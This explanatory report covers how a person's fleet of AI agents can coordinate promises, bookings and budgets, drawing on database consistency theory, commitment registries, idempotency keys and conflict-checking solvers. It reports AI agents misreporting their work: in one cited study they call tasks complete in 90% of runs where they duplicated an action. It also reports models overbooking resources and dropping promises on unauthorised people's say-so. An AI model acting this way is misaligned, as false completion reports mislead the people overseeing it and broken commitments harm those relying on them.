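Bailis and colleagues prove that a system can, without coordination, keep every copy valid, answer every request and merge its copies if and only if its operations pass this test. If they pass, each agent can act after checking only its own copy, because any later merge will be valid. If they fail, some pair of valid states breaks a rule when merged. Two agents that lose their connection can each reach one of those states without seeing a reason to stop, and the rule breaks when they reconnect and merge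 their copies.

**Adding a preference passes.** Two agents start from a valid state D₀. One records that Ana prefers mornings (p₁), and the other records that she likes to meet by video (p₂). The merged state, D₀ ∪ {p₁, p₂}, contains the same promises as D₀, and Ana's rules concern only promises, so it is valid. The proof also covers contradictory preferences, unless Ana has a rule against them.

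**Logging a fulfilled promise passes.** Every "fulfilled" entry must refer to a promise on record. Any such entry f in a merged state came from D₁ or D₂, and that state was valid, so it also contained the promise. Merging removes nothing, so the merged state contains the promise too. The proof fails if agents may delete promises, because one agent could delete a promise while another logs it as fulfilled. It is safer to mark a promise as closed and keep the record.

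**Taking the last slot fails.** Let D₀ be a state in which nobody has Thursday at 3 pm. Then

D₁ = D₀ ∪ {the publisher has Thursday at 3 pm}

D₂ = D₀ ∪ {the studio has Thursday at 3 pm}.

The states D₁ and D₂ each obey the rule of one promise per hour, but their combination, D₁ ∪ D₂, does not. If both agents may promise that hour, no software design can always let them do so immediately and also ensure that they never clash.

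The result of the test depends on the operation as well as the rule. Bailis and colleagues show that when a total must stay below a limit, subtracting from it passes the test but adding to it does not. Ana's agents could therefore record a refund or a cancelled job while they can't communicate with each other, but not a new purchase from the shared budget.

Whether agents need to coordinate can also depend on how a promise is worded. Two copies of a staff database have to coordinate if both can give a new employee the number 7, but not if each assigns any unused number from its own range. In the same way, Ana could apply escrow to hours instead of money by reserving mornings for her calendar agent and afternoons for her work agent. Each could then promise "an hour next week" without asking the other.

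Many ordinary operations need no coordination. Bailis and colleagues found that this was true of 10 of the 12 rules in a standard benchmark that models a wholesale supplier. Their prototype, which coordinated only where necessary, processed the benchmark's new orders 25 times faster than the best earlier result. Ana's fleet doesn't need that speed, but coordinating less lets more of its work continue through an outage.

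However, the test protects only the rules that someone has written down. If nobody has recorded that Ana wants just one tablet, two tablet orders will merge into a state that the test counts as valid. Bailis and colleagues advise anyone who cannot list all their rules to use serializable transactions. But agents tend to read far more than they need, so a database that enforces serializability may abort an agent's work because another agent added a line to an irrelevant file it had read. *CoAgent* treats serializability as the ideal, but notes that most overlaps between what one agent reads and another writes change nothing the first agent relies on.

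### When more information changes the answer

According to the CALM theorem (short for "consistency as logical monotonicity"), as described in *Keeping CALM* (2019), programs give consistent results without coordination if and only if they are monotone. A program is monotone if new information can add to its earlier outputs but never forces it to withdraw one.

The conclusion "Someone has promised Thursday at 3 pm" is monotone, meaning that once an agent has seen the promise, further records cannot make it false. "Nobody has promised Thursday at 3 pm" is not monotone, because the next record to arrive may contradict it. An agent with an old calendar can therefore safely turn down a request for an hour that looks taken. At worst, someone has since released the hour and Ana loses an opportunity. But the agent cannot safely accept a request for an hour that looks free, because someone may already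 have promised it.

The original proof covered only programs in Datalog, a query language based on logic. *A Preliminary Model of Coordination-free Consistency* (Li and Lee, 2025) proved the theorem in a simple model of distributed computation. Hellerstein's *Complete CALM* extends it to any system that can be described by a table of inputs and permitted outputs, including systems where several outputs are acceptable. His condition, lifted monotonicity, requires that if input j contains everything in input i, any finite set of outputs permitted at i has a common extension among the outputs permitted at j.

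Suppose the publisher and the studio have both asked for the same hour on Thursday. Ana's agents may give it to either, so there are two permitted outputs. No permitted output extends both, so the condition fails. Hellerstein calls such a choice "fateful" because it rules out a possibility that no remaining option can replace. He also shows that invariant confluence is a case of the same condition.

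The extension helps designers identify which choices need coordination and where to put it. If one stage of a system makes all of those choices, later stages need no coordination of their own. Ana could use a single log to decide who gets each hour. Her calendar copies, reminders and preparation notes could then be updated from the log at different times.

An agent can make even a fateful choice without communicating if it alone has the right to make that choice. For example, if only the calendar agent may promise Thursdays, it can do so while disconnected from the others. For budgets, Zhu and Wang (2026) prove in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* that agents must have exclusive shares, assigned in advance, if they need to be able to spend while cut off from one another.

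### Where promises differ from database entries

A database can abort a transaction because nobody outside has acted on it yet. But if the calendar agent emails an offer to the publisher and the database then rejects the booking, the publisher still has the offer. Ana's agents should therefore record a promise first and send it only after the database has accepted the record. If an agent crashes between the two steps, the worst result is an hour that stays blocked for no reason. If the agent sent the promise first, a crash before recording it would leave Ana with a promise that none of her other agents can see.

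Careful ordering still leaves some uncertainty, because the counterparty is not part of the transaction. If an agent pays for a monitor and the shop's reply gets lost, the agent cannot tell from Ana's records whether the payment went through. Zhu and Wang's design keeps the money reserved until there is reliable evidence either way. A counterparty can also change what Ana owes without updating her database, as the publisher does by sending the manuscript.

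*Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) adapts database transactions to agents and proposes rolling back whatever can be undone and compensating for the rest. Zhu and Wang regard compensation for payments and messages as useful but weaker than prevention. A refund returns the money, but the studio still has no interview after an apology. Hellerstein's model suits promises better than ordinary transactions do because it treats every output as final in case someone has already acted on it.

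Sun and colleagues also note that agents can interfere with one another through prompts, memories and tool budgets, and that they often discover what they need only as they work. A database can detect a clash only in the data that agents read and write through it. If Ana's exclusivity clause exists only in a PDF attached to an email, serializability will not prevent a clash with the rival's workshop.

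The table below gives the weakest guarantee that is sufficient for each kind of action. It assumes that agents record a promise before sending it and that the database contains the facts the rule depends on. *TOKI* (2026), a design for long-term memory in language-model agents, uses the same minimum levels for the underlying errors, with snapshot isolation to prevent lost updates and serializability to prevent write skew.

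| What the agent does | Rule at stake | Can it go ahead alone? | Weakest sufficient guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a preference | None | Yes | Eventual consistency |
| Records a refund or a cancelled job | Total stays within the limit | Yes | Eventual consistency |
| Gives an order a reference number | No number appears twice | Yes, if each agent has its own range | Eventual consistency |
| Logs a fulfilled promise | The promise must be on record | Yes, if nobody deletes promises | Causal consistency |
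| Promises a particular hour | One promise per hour | No | Snapshot isolation if each hour has one record; otherwise serializability |
| Orders the one tablet Ana needs | At most one order | No | Snapshot isolation if the need has one record; otherwise serializability |
| Accepts a job or spends from the shared budget | Total stays within the limit | No | Snapshot isolation if every agent updates one running total; otherwise serializability |
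| Signs an exclusivity clause or accepts work from a rival | No work for competitors | No | Serializability |
| Reports whether Ana is free, without booking anything | The answer must be current | No | Linearizability, and the answer may be out of date a moment later |

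## What should a shared record of promises contain, and who may change it?

Ana has to decide what her agents record about each promise, because a consistency model can only protect facts that are in the database. A calendar entry that reads "Thursday 3 pm, publisher" blocks the hour, but it does not show the work agent whether the publisher has accepted, when the offer lapses, or who could agree to move the call. A commitment registry, the shared record of what Ana owes, has to include those details, and it needs rules about who may change them.

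A complete record does not by itself stop an agent from overbooking. *OutfitterBench* (Huang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gave seven language models a simulated outdoor-equipment rental shop to run for 200 days. Each agent could look up every booking, but the shop's software confirmed new ones without checking whether the equipment would be available. For the three models with the most reliable schedules, roughly 2% to 5% of confirmations left an earlier booking short of equipment on the projected schedule, compared with 14% to 20% for the other four. GPT 6.1 Sol, which made the most money, looked up a booking for the shop's only long-running lantern and then promised the lantern to another customer for overlapping dates. The newer customer collected it first, and the shop had to cancel the older booking.

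DeepSeek V4.1 Flash detected that it would have only one usable chair for a confirmed booking of three. It wrongly inferred from the confirmation that the shop must allow returned chairs to go out again the same day, and the chairs were still in cleaning when the customer arrived. If a registry checks capacity before it confirms anything, agents can treat a confirmation as evidence that the capacity exists, as DeepSeek did. Each model played only two seasons, so the rates above are rough.

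### What an entry contains

An entry starts with the slots of a commitment (debtor, creditor, condition and outcome). Ana is always the debtor, so her registry can leave that slot out. It also needs several other fields, shown here for her call with the publisher.

| Field | Entry | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | P-17 | A repeated request creates a second promise |
| Creditor | The publisher | An agent accepts a release from the wrong person |
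| Exact terms and version | One-hour call about the manuscript, Thursday 3 pm; version 1 | An agent checks one version and agrees to another |
| Condition | The manuscript arrives | Nobody can tell whether Ana owes the call yet |
| Deadline | Wednesday noon for the manuscript | The hour stays blocked after the offer has lapsed |
| Resources held | Thursday, 3 to 4 pm | Another agent promises the same hour |
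| Agent that promised | Calendar agent | Nobody knows which conversation to consult |
| Authority | Ana's standing instruction to offer calls to existing clients | Nobody can show that the agent was allowed to promise |
| State, and who last changed it | Offered; calendar agent, Monday 10:00 | An agent carries out a promise that the creditor has released |

*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, describes a stored item as a value plus seven other fields for matters such as authority, scope and provenance. Most memory systems for agents explicitly represent only the value, and a system that has discarded the rest cannot recover it later.

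The record should identify the version of the terms, because terms change during a negotiation. Ana's work agent might check a client's draft contract, find no exclusivity clause, and then accept a revised draft that has one. In the design by Eberhardt and Habiba, every revised offer is a new record, and an acceptance must name the exact version. *When AI Agents Commit* (2026) goes further and permanently binds an identifier to its exact content, so no agent can reuse the identifier for different terms, even after an aborted transaction.

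The terms must also cap what Ana could owe. If a printer quotes "$300 plus shipping at cost", the registry has no maximum amount to hold. Eberhardt and Habiba's design does not let an agent accept such an offer on its own.

Authority and capacity need separate checks. Ana may have $500 left and still not want her calendar agent to spend it. *Agent libOS* (2026), a runtime for agents, also separates the two. Its budget limits how much permitted work an agent may do but does not grant permission. For Eberhardt and Habiba, a grant of authority lists the permitted actions and counterparties, a spending limit and a period of validity. An agent may narrow the authority it passes to another agent but not widen it.

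### How an agent reserves, confirms and cancels

Suppose the work agent wants to offer the games studio Friday at 10 am.

1. **Reserve.** The agent asks the runtime for a hold on the hour. In one transaction, the runtime checks that the hour is free and that the agent has authority, then writes an entry in the state "held". The hold expires after, say, ten minutes.
2. **Confirm.** The agent drafts its offer. The runtime checks that the hold is still in force, changes the state to "offered", stores the exact message and only then sends it.
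3. **Cancel.** If the agent drops the idea before the message goes out, the runtime cancels the hold and frees the hour. The studio has heard nothing, so Ana owes it nothing.

The reservation has to change the record, because a check alone doesn't hold the hour for the agent. In *HiMAP-Travel*, a CHECK operation only tests whether an action would be valid. A separate COMMIT operation updates the record if every rule still holds, and otherwise returns an error that prompts the agent to plan again. *Agent libOS* also separates reservations from preflight checks, which hold nothing.

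A timer can safely end a hold if the offer hasn't been sent. Once it has been sent, not having seen a reply doesn't prove that Ana is free, because the publisher's manuscript may have arrived without the runtime reading it. The runtime should mark the offer as lapsed only after reading everything that arrived before Wednesday noon. *Agent libOS* applies a similar rule to budgets. It frees a reservation if the operation certainly never started, but if the outcome is unclear, it charges the full reserved amount unless it has a better measurement.

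The same reasoning gives a rule for each change of state:

| Change | Who may cause it | Ana's hour or money |
|---|---|---|
| New to held | An authorised agent, if the runtime's checks pass | Reserved |
| Held to expired or cancelled | The clock, or the agent that asked for the hold | Free again |
| Held to offered | The runtime, when it sends the offer | Still reserved |
| Offered to lapsed | The clock, once the runtime has read everything that arrived in time | Free again |
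| Offered to withdrawn | Ana or an authorised agent | Free once the creditor can no longer accept |
| Offered to owed | The creditor, by meeting the condition | Still reserved |
| Offered or owed to released | The creditor, or someone the creditor has named | Free again |
| Owed to fulfilled | Ana, by doing what she promised | Used |
| Owed to broken | Ana, by cancelling or failing to perform | Perhaps free, but Ana may owe amends |

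### When an agent asks twice

Networks lose messages, so an agent may request a hold, get no reply and ask again. The registry should then return the original hold instead of creating another. The usual tool is an idempotency key, a unique label that an agent attaches to a request and repeats on every retry. A service that accepts these keys carries out each labeled request at most once.

Checking whether a request succeeded before retrying it does not always prevent duplicates. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) tested nine models in a sandbox of services for tasks such as charging customers and sending email, and made some requests time out. The six frontier models duplicated a request in 0.5% of episodes when it had succeeded and only the reply was lost, because they usually checked first, but in 56% when the request was still on its way.

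Li also proves that no amount of checking can solve this unless the agent knows the longest possible delay. As in Heng's theorem about hidden facts, the agent can't tell two cases apart, here a lost request and a late one. If it resends the request to finish the task when the original was lost, it will also create a duplicate when the original was only late.

Waiting helps only if the delay is short and predictable. In one test, delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours. A policy that waited an hour before checking completed every action exactly once in 84% of episodes, and episodes took about 50 simulated minutes each. Software that attached keys automatically did so in 94% of episodes, which took a minute and a half each.

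When every service accepted keys, the overall rate of duplicates fell from 28% to 4%, even though the agents had to attach the keys themselves. The remaining duplicates came from agents that left the key off the first attempt or changed it on the retry, such as by adding "-retry1". Ana's runtime should therefore assign one key to each request and keep it fixed. It also shouldn't rely on agents to report duplicates, since they called the task complete in 90% of the episodes where they had made one.

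Ana can require keys in her own registry, but not in a shop's ordering system. A key also identifies only a repeat of the same request. Her two tablet orders came from different agents, so they would have different keys, and both would go through.

### Three hotels and one budget

Eberhardt and Habiba work out reservation and confirmation in detail in Talea, their design for the airline with stranded passengers. In their example, the airline needs 300 rooms and has a budget of 200,000 dirhams (AED). Before it accepts an offer o, its gateway, which is trusted software like Ana's runtime, calculates the most the deal could cost, E(o). It accepts only if

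committed + held + E(o) ≤ budget.

"Committed" is the total for deals the airline knows a hotel has confirmed. "Held" is the total for offers that the airline has accepted but whose outcome it does not yet know. The three deals might proceed like this:

| Step | Committed | Held | Left of AED 200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline accepts 120 rooms at AED 600 from hotel A | 0 | 72,000 | 128,000 |
| Airline accepts 100 rooms at AED 580 from hotel B | 0 | 130,000 | 70,000 |
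| Hotel A confirms | 72,000 | 58,000 | 70,000 |
| Airline accepts 80 rooms at AED 650 from hotel C | 72,000 | 110,000 | 18,000 |

The holds matter most after the second step, when no hotel has confirmed anything. A gateway that counted only confirmed deals would still show the full AED 200,000 as available. Each hotel likewise checks that the rooms it has allocated, plus those in the new deal, do not exceed its capacity.

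The airline's gateway makes the check and four writes in a single transaction: the hold, a reference to the exact offer, the evidence of authority, and the outgoing message. If it checked first and wrote the hold later, two acceptances could use the same money. If it made the writes separately, a crash could leave some of them missing. The airline might then have accepted an offer without holding the money for it, or be holding money for an offer it never accepted. It might also be unable to show later that its agent was entitled to accept, or the hotel might never receive the acceptance.

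A separate process sends the stored messages, and after a crash it resends the same bytes under the same key. A uniqueness rule allows only one entry for each combination of organisation, deal, version and action, so a repeated acceptance cannot reserve the money twice.

For each version of a deal, the hotel records either a confirmation or a closure and cannot change it afterwards. If the airline has heard nothing by the deadline, it keeps the money on hold, because the hotel may have confirmed and its message may be late. The airline releases the money only after a verified closure.

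Eberhardt and Habiba prove that these rules keep the airline within its budget. Let U be the sum of the committed and held amounts. An acceptance raises U only if the new total stays within the budget. A confirmation moves an amount from held to committed, so U stays the same, and a closure can only lower it. Late or repeated messages change nothing. Therefore, if U starts within the budget, it stays there. But one unresponsive hotel can tie up AED 72,000 indefinitely.

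Confidentiality limits who can see all this. A hotel that learned late in the evening that the airline was still 80 rooms short could raise its price. Each deal therefore has its own channel, and no record in one channel refers to another. The airline links all three in a private record. An auditor who later joins the airline's side could use it to find out why the airline got 120 rooms from hotel A at one price and 80 from hotel C at another. The hotels see no more than they would in ordinary signed correspondence, so any benefit of the shared record has to come from its use inside the airline. Ana's registry likewise belongs on her side, though her agents may not each need to read all of it.

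Most of Talea exists only as a specification. Eberhardt and Habiba built a single-operator sandbox in which agents exchanged signed records. After a restart, a weather agent used the recovered history to answer a follow-up question. They did not build the gateways, the holds or the private deal channels. The hotels and prices are invented.

Eberhardt and Habiba also wrote a program that explored every reachable state of a simplified model with two deals. Its three standard configurations had 448, 448 and 576 states, and no state broke the rules. Without the budget check, the model could overspend. When it freed money at the deadline, a confirmed booking could lose its funding. This is good evidence that the checks are necessary, but it does not show how well real agents would work with them. As they acknowledge, the protection comes from familiar database techniques, which would work just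 as well without Talea's shared conversation record.

### When Ana and the publisher disagree about what she owes

Each hotel in Talea settles a deal by recording one permanent answer. Ana's publisher has only an inbox, and messages can cross. Suppose the calendar agent hears nothing about its offer and sends it again on Tuesday, while the publisher's refusal is already on its way. When the refusal arrives, Ana's side marks the hour as free. But the publisher receives the repeated offer after refusing, and may think it still stands. If the work agent then gives the hour to the studio and the publisher sends the manuscript after all, the studio and the publisher will both expect Ana on Thursday at 3 pm.

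Chopra and Singh (2009), in *Multiagent Commitment Alignment*, analyse this kind of disagreement. (Their "alignment" has nothing to do with aligning AI with human values.) Two parties are aligned on a commitment if

the creditor infers the commitment ⇒ the debtor infers it too.

The rule applies in only one direction because a debtor who wrongly believes a promise exists does the creditor no harm. In that case, Ana would keep an hour free needlessly.

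Their remedy is to change what the messages mean, so that both sides reach the same conclusion. Repeating an offer has no effect if the same commitment, or a stronger one, has held before. A refusal still counts if it arrives before the offer it answers. In the example, both sides would conclude that the call is off. To make the offer again, the calendar agent would have to label it as new.

A withdrawal that crosses with the manuscript is harder to handle, because both sides may have acted in good faith. Chopra and Singh have the parties agree in advance which takes priority. Ana must renew her promise if the manuscript does, and the publisher must release her if the withdrawal does. The creditor must also tell the debtor when a condition comes true, and the debtor must tell the creditor when it has performed. Chopra and Singh prove that these rules produce alignment whenever the parties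 have sent all the required notices and no message is in transit. The proof assumes that every message arrives and that each sender's messages arrive in the order they were sent.

Chopra and Singh (2015), in *Generalized Commitment Alignment*, found that these rules could make separate promises interfere with each other. If a bookseller owed a customer two books and cancelled one while the payment was on its way, resolving the disagreement could cancel both promises. Their newer scheme gives every commitment a transaction identifier. A cancellation or release permanently ends the whole transaction, and a new offer needs a new identifier. Messages can then arrive in any order without a priority rule, but the parties must still notify each other, and every message must eventually arrive.

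Under the newer scheme, a withdrawal always takes precedence over the manuscript. Once the publisher has read the withdrawal, neither record shows a promise. But under the rules of Telang and colleagues, cancelling a promise after its condition has been met is a breach, so Ana may have wronged the publisher even though the records match.

Both papers give proofs but report no trials, and their schemes work only if the counterparty follows the same rules. On her own, Ana can give every new offer its own reference and never revive an old one. She can also keep a withdrawn hour on hold until the publisher acknowledges the withdrawal.

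### Can agents keep the record themselves?

Wei and colleagues found that some models drop a promise when a bystander tells them to. They also tested a ledger that the agent writes itself. They ran each model through 1,440 scripted office chats, in which the promise fell due one or twenty steps after someone tried to cancel it. Only the colleague who received the promise, a delegate that colleague had named, or someone the operator's policy authorised could release the assistant from it. By default, a manager could not. If someone merely reported that the colleague had cancelled, the assistant was supposed to ask.

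A record that omits releases could make agents more likely to carry out promises they no longer owe. Wei and colleagues showed models an accurate note of an open promise and the person it was for, but did not update the note when that person released the promise. Gemma-4-12B then carried out released promises in 74% of runs, up from 53%, and gpt-6-luna did so in 37%, up from 21%. When the note also recorded the release, the rates fell to 32% and 3%. A registry entry therefore needs to include the promise's current state as well as its creditor.

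In the ledger test, the agent had one tool for adding promises and another for changing their status to open, released, done or on hold. The software showed the agent the ledger after every message. Wei and colleagues ran the test with and without a one-paragraph policy on who may cancel a request.

| Model | Carried out a released promise: no ledger → ledger | Recorded a false release: ledger → ledger and policy | Correct overall: policy → policy and ledger |
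|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 67% → 6% | 67% → 46% | 44% → 48% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 4% → 0% | 77% → 1% | 63% → 73% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 53% → 4% | 84% → 14% | 59% → 67% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32% → 24% | 85% → 68% | 35% → 40% |
| gpt-6-luna | 21% → 0% | 42% → 0% | 49% → 83% |

The ledger nearly eliminated one error but made agents more likely to drop promises wrongly. Without the policy, they often recorded a release from a peer, manager or bot that had no right to grant one, and then acted on it. After adjusting for ordinary forgetting, the ledger raised the rate at which Qwen3.5-9B wrongly dropped promises from 9% to 67%. Adding the policy helped a great deal, except with Llama and, to a lesser extent, Qwen3.5-9B. The gain in overall accuracy from adding a ledger to the policy is statistically clear only for gpt-6-luna.

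These chats involved a single assistant and scripted colleagues, and the software had already written the first ledger entry. In Ana's fleet, an agent would also have to notice that it had made a promise.

### What the runtime should control

An agent that writes its own ledger can record promises that wouldn't fit a fixed form, such as a casual "I owe you one". But it may not act on what it records. Llama recorded valid releases in 97% of runs and still carried out about a quarter of the promises it had been released from.

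A runtime can enforce the parts of the rule that need no judgement. It can compare the sender of a cancellation with the creditor in the entry, so a message from the studio could not release Ana from her promise to the publisher. This should prevent many of the false releases in the experiment, if the runtime can identify senders reliably. Wei and colleagues did not test such a check, because they relied on the agent to apply the rule in its instructions. In Heng's budget trials, however, agents kept breaking a limit they could see until the runtime refused further commands.

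Heng notes that the runtime can enforce only the distinctions in its own records. If the work agent tells a client "you'll have the sketches by Friday" in an ordinary email, the runtime may record the email but not the promise, because interpreting that sentence takes a language model.

Heng therefore has the model propose changes and the runtime decide whether they take effect. In Ana's fleet, an agent would read the messages and draft the entries. The runtime would assign identifiers, verify senders, check capacity and change the state. An agent could still miss a promise in the messages, but it could no longer free an hour at the wrong person's request.

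### One registry or several

Ana could keep a single registry for all her agents or let each agent keep its own copy. A single registry lets the runtime add up committed and held amounts together, but her agents must wait when it is unavailable, and anyone who breaks into it can see all her dealings. Eberhardt and Habiba think a database and a message queue may be enough for a stable workflow run by one trusted team.

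Separate records make more sense between organisations, which have no common owner. In Talea, each organisation's repository keeps its own entries in order, but entries in different repositories have no shared order. Timestamps therefore cannot prove which of two organisations acted first, and each record has to name the earlier ones it depends on. Ana would have the same problem if her three agents kept separate logs. She would do better to require all three to reserve through one registry that she controls, while the publisher and the studio keep their own records of what she owes them.

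Even a central registry protects a resource only if people and agents have to go through the registry to use it. Eberhardt and Habiba point out that a separate database cannot stop a hotel from overselling if other systems can also allocate its rooms. So when Ana makes an appointment or payment herself, she has to enter it in the registry.

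## How can an agent tell that a new promise conflicts with an old one?

If Ana's registry gives exact times and amounts, an ordinary program can check whether a new promise conflicts with the old ones. It is harder to catch a conflict with an obligation that nobody entered, such as a deadline Ana agreed to in an email three months ago. An agent has to find and understand that email before any program can check new promises against the deadline.

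### Can Ana keep all of them?

Günay and Yolum, in *Engineering Conflict-Free Multiagent Systems*, call a set of commitments feasible if events can still unfold so that the debtor, the agent that made them, fulfils every one. Their example of an infeasible set is a conference reviewer who has time to read three papers but is assigned five. Feasibility doesn't guarantee that the debtor will keep every promise, since a reviewer assigned only three papers may still forget one. But if a set is infeasible, the debtor will break at least one promise unless the promises or the resources change.

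To test feasibility, Günay and Yolum translate the commitments into a constraint satisfaction problem. *A Formal Framework for Reasoning about Agents' Independence in Self-organizing Multi-agent Systems* (2021) defines such a problem as a triple (X, D, C):

- X is a set of variables, the things to decide.
- D gives each variable a domain, the values it may take.
- C is a set of constraints, which rule out some combinations of values.

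Programs called solvers search for a solution, which gives every variable a value without breaking a constraint. If the translation is right, a solution is a plan for keeping every promise, and if there is no solution, no such plan exists.

Suppose Ana has eight free hours before a deadline. Her work agent has promised a poster, which takes four hours, and a logo, which takes three. A third client now asks for a sketch, which takes two. Number the free hours 1 to 8, and assume that Ana does each job in one unbroken block. The variables are the hours in which she starts the poster (p), the logo (l) and the sketch (s). Each job has to finish by the end of hour 8, so the domains are

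p ∈ {1, …, 5}, l ∈ {1, …, 6}, s ∈ {1, …, 7}.

No two jobs may overlap, which gives three constraints:

p + 4 ≤ l or l + 3 ≤ p

p + 4 ≤ s or s + 2 ≤ p

l + 3 ≤ s or s + 2 ≤ l

Any two of the jobs fit in the eight hours available. The poster and the logo take seven hours, the poster and the sketch six, and the logo and the sketch five. An agent that checked the sketch against the poster, and then against the logo, would find no conflict and accept. But all three jobs take nine hours. If the solver puts the poster in hours 1 to 4 and the logo in hours 5 to 7, only hour 8 is left for the sketch, which needs two hours. The solver then goes back and tries other starting times, but none of the 5 × 6 × 7 = 210 combinations works.

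The agent should therefore test the new promise together with everything Ana has already promised. One test is enough, because a timetable that works for the whole set also works for every part of it. With 20 promises, comparing every pair would take 190 checks and could still miss a conflict.

In this example, adding up the hours would have given the same answer with less effort. But jobs may not fit even when their total does. Suppose the eight hours are split evenly between Wednesday and Thursday, and Ana has promised two three-hour jobs and one two-hour job. The jobs add up to exactly eight hours, but once she has put a three-hour job on each day, only one hour is left on each, so the two-hour job doesn't fit on either.

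Günay's doctoral thesis, *Generating, ranking, and enacting commitment protocols* (2013), applies the feasibility check during negotiation, so agents bargain only over sets of commitments they could carry out. Ana's work agent could do the same and offer the third client a one-hour sketch or a later deadline.

### Offers that may never fall due

An agent that leaves offers out of the check can miss a conflict, even though an offer takes up no time until the creditor meets its condition. *Detecting Conflicts in Commitments* (Günay and Yolum, 2011) gives the example of Charlie, a car-rental agent with one car free for the week. He offers it to Sally for days 4 to 7 if she pays by day 3, and to Linus for days 6 and 7 if he uses a voucher by day 5.

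The program reports a possible conflict on day 1, when Charlie makes the offers and can still withdraw one without breaking a promise. Sally pays on day 2 and Linus uses his voucher on day 4, which makes the conflict definite. A program that tracked each promise separately would not detect the conflict until day 6, when Linus's rental should start and Sally still has the car.

Whether two promises clash also depends on how they refer to time. Günay and Yolum give a rule for each combination, which applies when the two outcomes cannot both hold at once:

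| One promise | The other promise | They clash if |
|---|---|---|
| At some moment in a period | At some moment in a period | Both periods are the same single moment |
| At some moment in a period | Throughout a period | The second period covers all of the first |
| Throughout a period | Throughout a period | The periods overlap |

For example, if Ana is running a workshop all Thursday morning, she can still promise the publisher a quick call "some time on Thursday", but not "some time on Thursday morning". The rules compare only two promises at a time, so they would miss the clash between the poster, the logo and the sketch. Günay and Yolum left conflicts among three or more promises to later work.

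When Ana has several offers open, she is safe if she could keep her promises under every combination of acceptances that can occur. If the recipients could all accept, the agent can run one check that treats every offer as accepted. But if Ana has told two clients that the first to reply gets the hour, only one of them can hold her to it, so the agent should check each acceptance separately.

Careful wording can prevent a conflict. In another of Günay and Yolum's examples, a reviewer must review every paper the chair assigns and must not review papers by colleagues. The two duties clash if the chair assigns a colleague's paper. Limiting the first duty to papers by non-colleagues prevents this. Similarly, Ana's calendar agent could offer workshops only to companies that don't compete with the sportswear brand. Someone would still have to tell the program which companies compete, just as Charlie's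 program has to be given the rule that two people cannot rent one car at the same time.

### When Ana doesn't know how long a job will take

Günay and Yolum point out that a debtor often learns what a promise requires only while carrying it out. The four hours for Ana's poster and the three for the logo are estimates. Suppose each job is equally likely to take an hour less than expected, the expected time, or an hour more, independently of the other. The estimates add up to seven hours, which fits, but in one case out of nine, both jobs run over and take nine hours in total.

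Now the work agent adds a job that will take exactly one hour. The estimates add up to exactly eight hours, so a solver that uses them still finds a timetable. But Ana now misses the deadline whenever the poster and the logo together take eight or nine hours. That happens in three cases out of nine, so the extra job has tripled her risk.

An agent can run the check twice, first with the longest plausible durations and then with the shortest. If the jobs fit at their longest, it can accept. If they don't fit at their shortest, it should decline or propose other terms. If they fit at their shortest but not at their longest, the decision depends on how much risk Ana will tolerate, which may be more for a rough sketch than for a printer's deadline.

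### Which promises are in the way

If a solver returns only "no solution", Ana can't tell what she could change. *Commitment Management Through Constraint Reification* (Chalmers, Preece and colleagues, 2004) addresses this problem for virtual organisations, which are groups of independent firms that pool their resources and act as one supplier. When a new request arrives, the group must work out whether it can accept and, if not, which existing promises prevent it.

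In their example, one firm can supply 12 units of a resource at a time and another can supply 10, so the pool has 22. Time runs in ten slots. The firms already have three commitments:

- c1 takes 5 units in slots 1 to 5.
- c2 takes 3 units in slots 7 to 10.
- c3 takes 5 units in slots 1 to 7.

A customer now asks for 15 units in each of the ten slots. The pool is 3 units short in each of slots 1 to 5, where c1 and c3 leave only 12 free, and 1 unit short in slot 7, where c2 and c3 overlap. Checking a shared supply slot by slot like this is called cumulative scheduling.

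Chalmers and colleagues then use reification, which gives each commitment a variable that is 1 if a plan keeps the commitment and 0 if it breaks it. The solver can now search for plans that break some promises, and the firms can fix a variable at 1 to protect a promise they refuse to break. Chalmers and colleagues compare plans by adding up the revenue from every commitment a plan keeps or adds and subtracting a penalty for every one it breaks. In the example, c1 earns 5, c2 earns 12, c3 earns 7 and the new request would earn 15, and the penalty for each broken promise is 5.

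| Plan | Promises broken | Revenue minus penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the request | None | 5 + 12 + 7 = 24 |
| Accept it | c1 and c2 | 15 + 7 − 10 = 12 |
| Accept it | c3 | 15 + 5 + 12 − 5 = 27 |
| Accept it | c1 and c3 | 15 + 12 − 10 = 17 |

Breaking c1 alone would still leave slot 7 one unit short. Breaking c3 is enough, so the last plan breaks more promises than it needs to. By this formula, the firms should accept the request and break c3, even though they could keep every promise by refusing.

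Ana could use the same method more cautiously. Her runtime could fix every existing promise at 1 and check whether the new one can also be 1. If it can't, the solver could look for the smallest change to the new promise that makes it fit. It could also list the old promises that Ana might ask a creditor to move. The method should carry over to Ana's hours, but Chalmers and colleagues illustrate it with this one small case and report no measurements on larger ones.

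### How hard the problem is

Constraint satisfaction is NP-complete in general. A finished timetable is quick to check, but no known method finds one quickly in every case, and the worst cases can take exponentially longer as the problem grows. Ten jobs that could each start in any of 40 hours can be scheduled in 40¹⁰ ways, or about ten quadrillion. Chalmers and colleagues note that the number of possible plans grows exponentially as firms and commitments are added.

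Solvers avoid most of that work by discarding many combinations at once. When the poster takes hours 1 to 4, for example, the solver can ignore every timetable that starts the logo in those hours. Many of Ana's promises don't need a search. A program can check fixed appointments by sorting them and looking for overlaps, and it can check spending by adding up the amounts. The difficult cases have many flexible jobs and little spare time. Ana can set a time limit for these, and her agents should treat an unfinished search as a reason not to promise yet.

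Some promises also depend on steps that must happen in order. Ana may need a client's photographs before she can start a layout, and the finished layout before she can book a printer. A planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions, suits these cases better than a timetable. *A First-Order Formalization of Commitments and Goals for Planning* describes commitments in a form that lets an off-the-shelf planner test whether the parties can carry them out.

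### When the facts are scattered through a record

A solver can only use the constraints it is given. *PACE* (Kim, Jang and Kim, 2026) tests whether language models can find a conflict when the relevant facts are scattered through a long personal record. The dataset has 3,249 requests to a personal assistant across 185 invented users. Each user's record contains about 2,035 short facts, and about four of them decide any given request. The assistant has to say whether it should carry out the request and explain why. About half of the requests are harmless, so an assistant can't do well by refusing everything.

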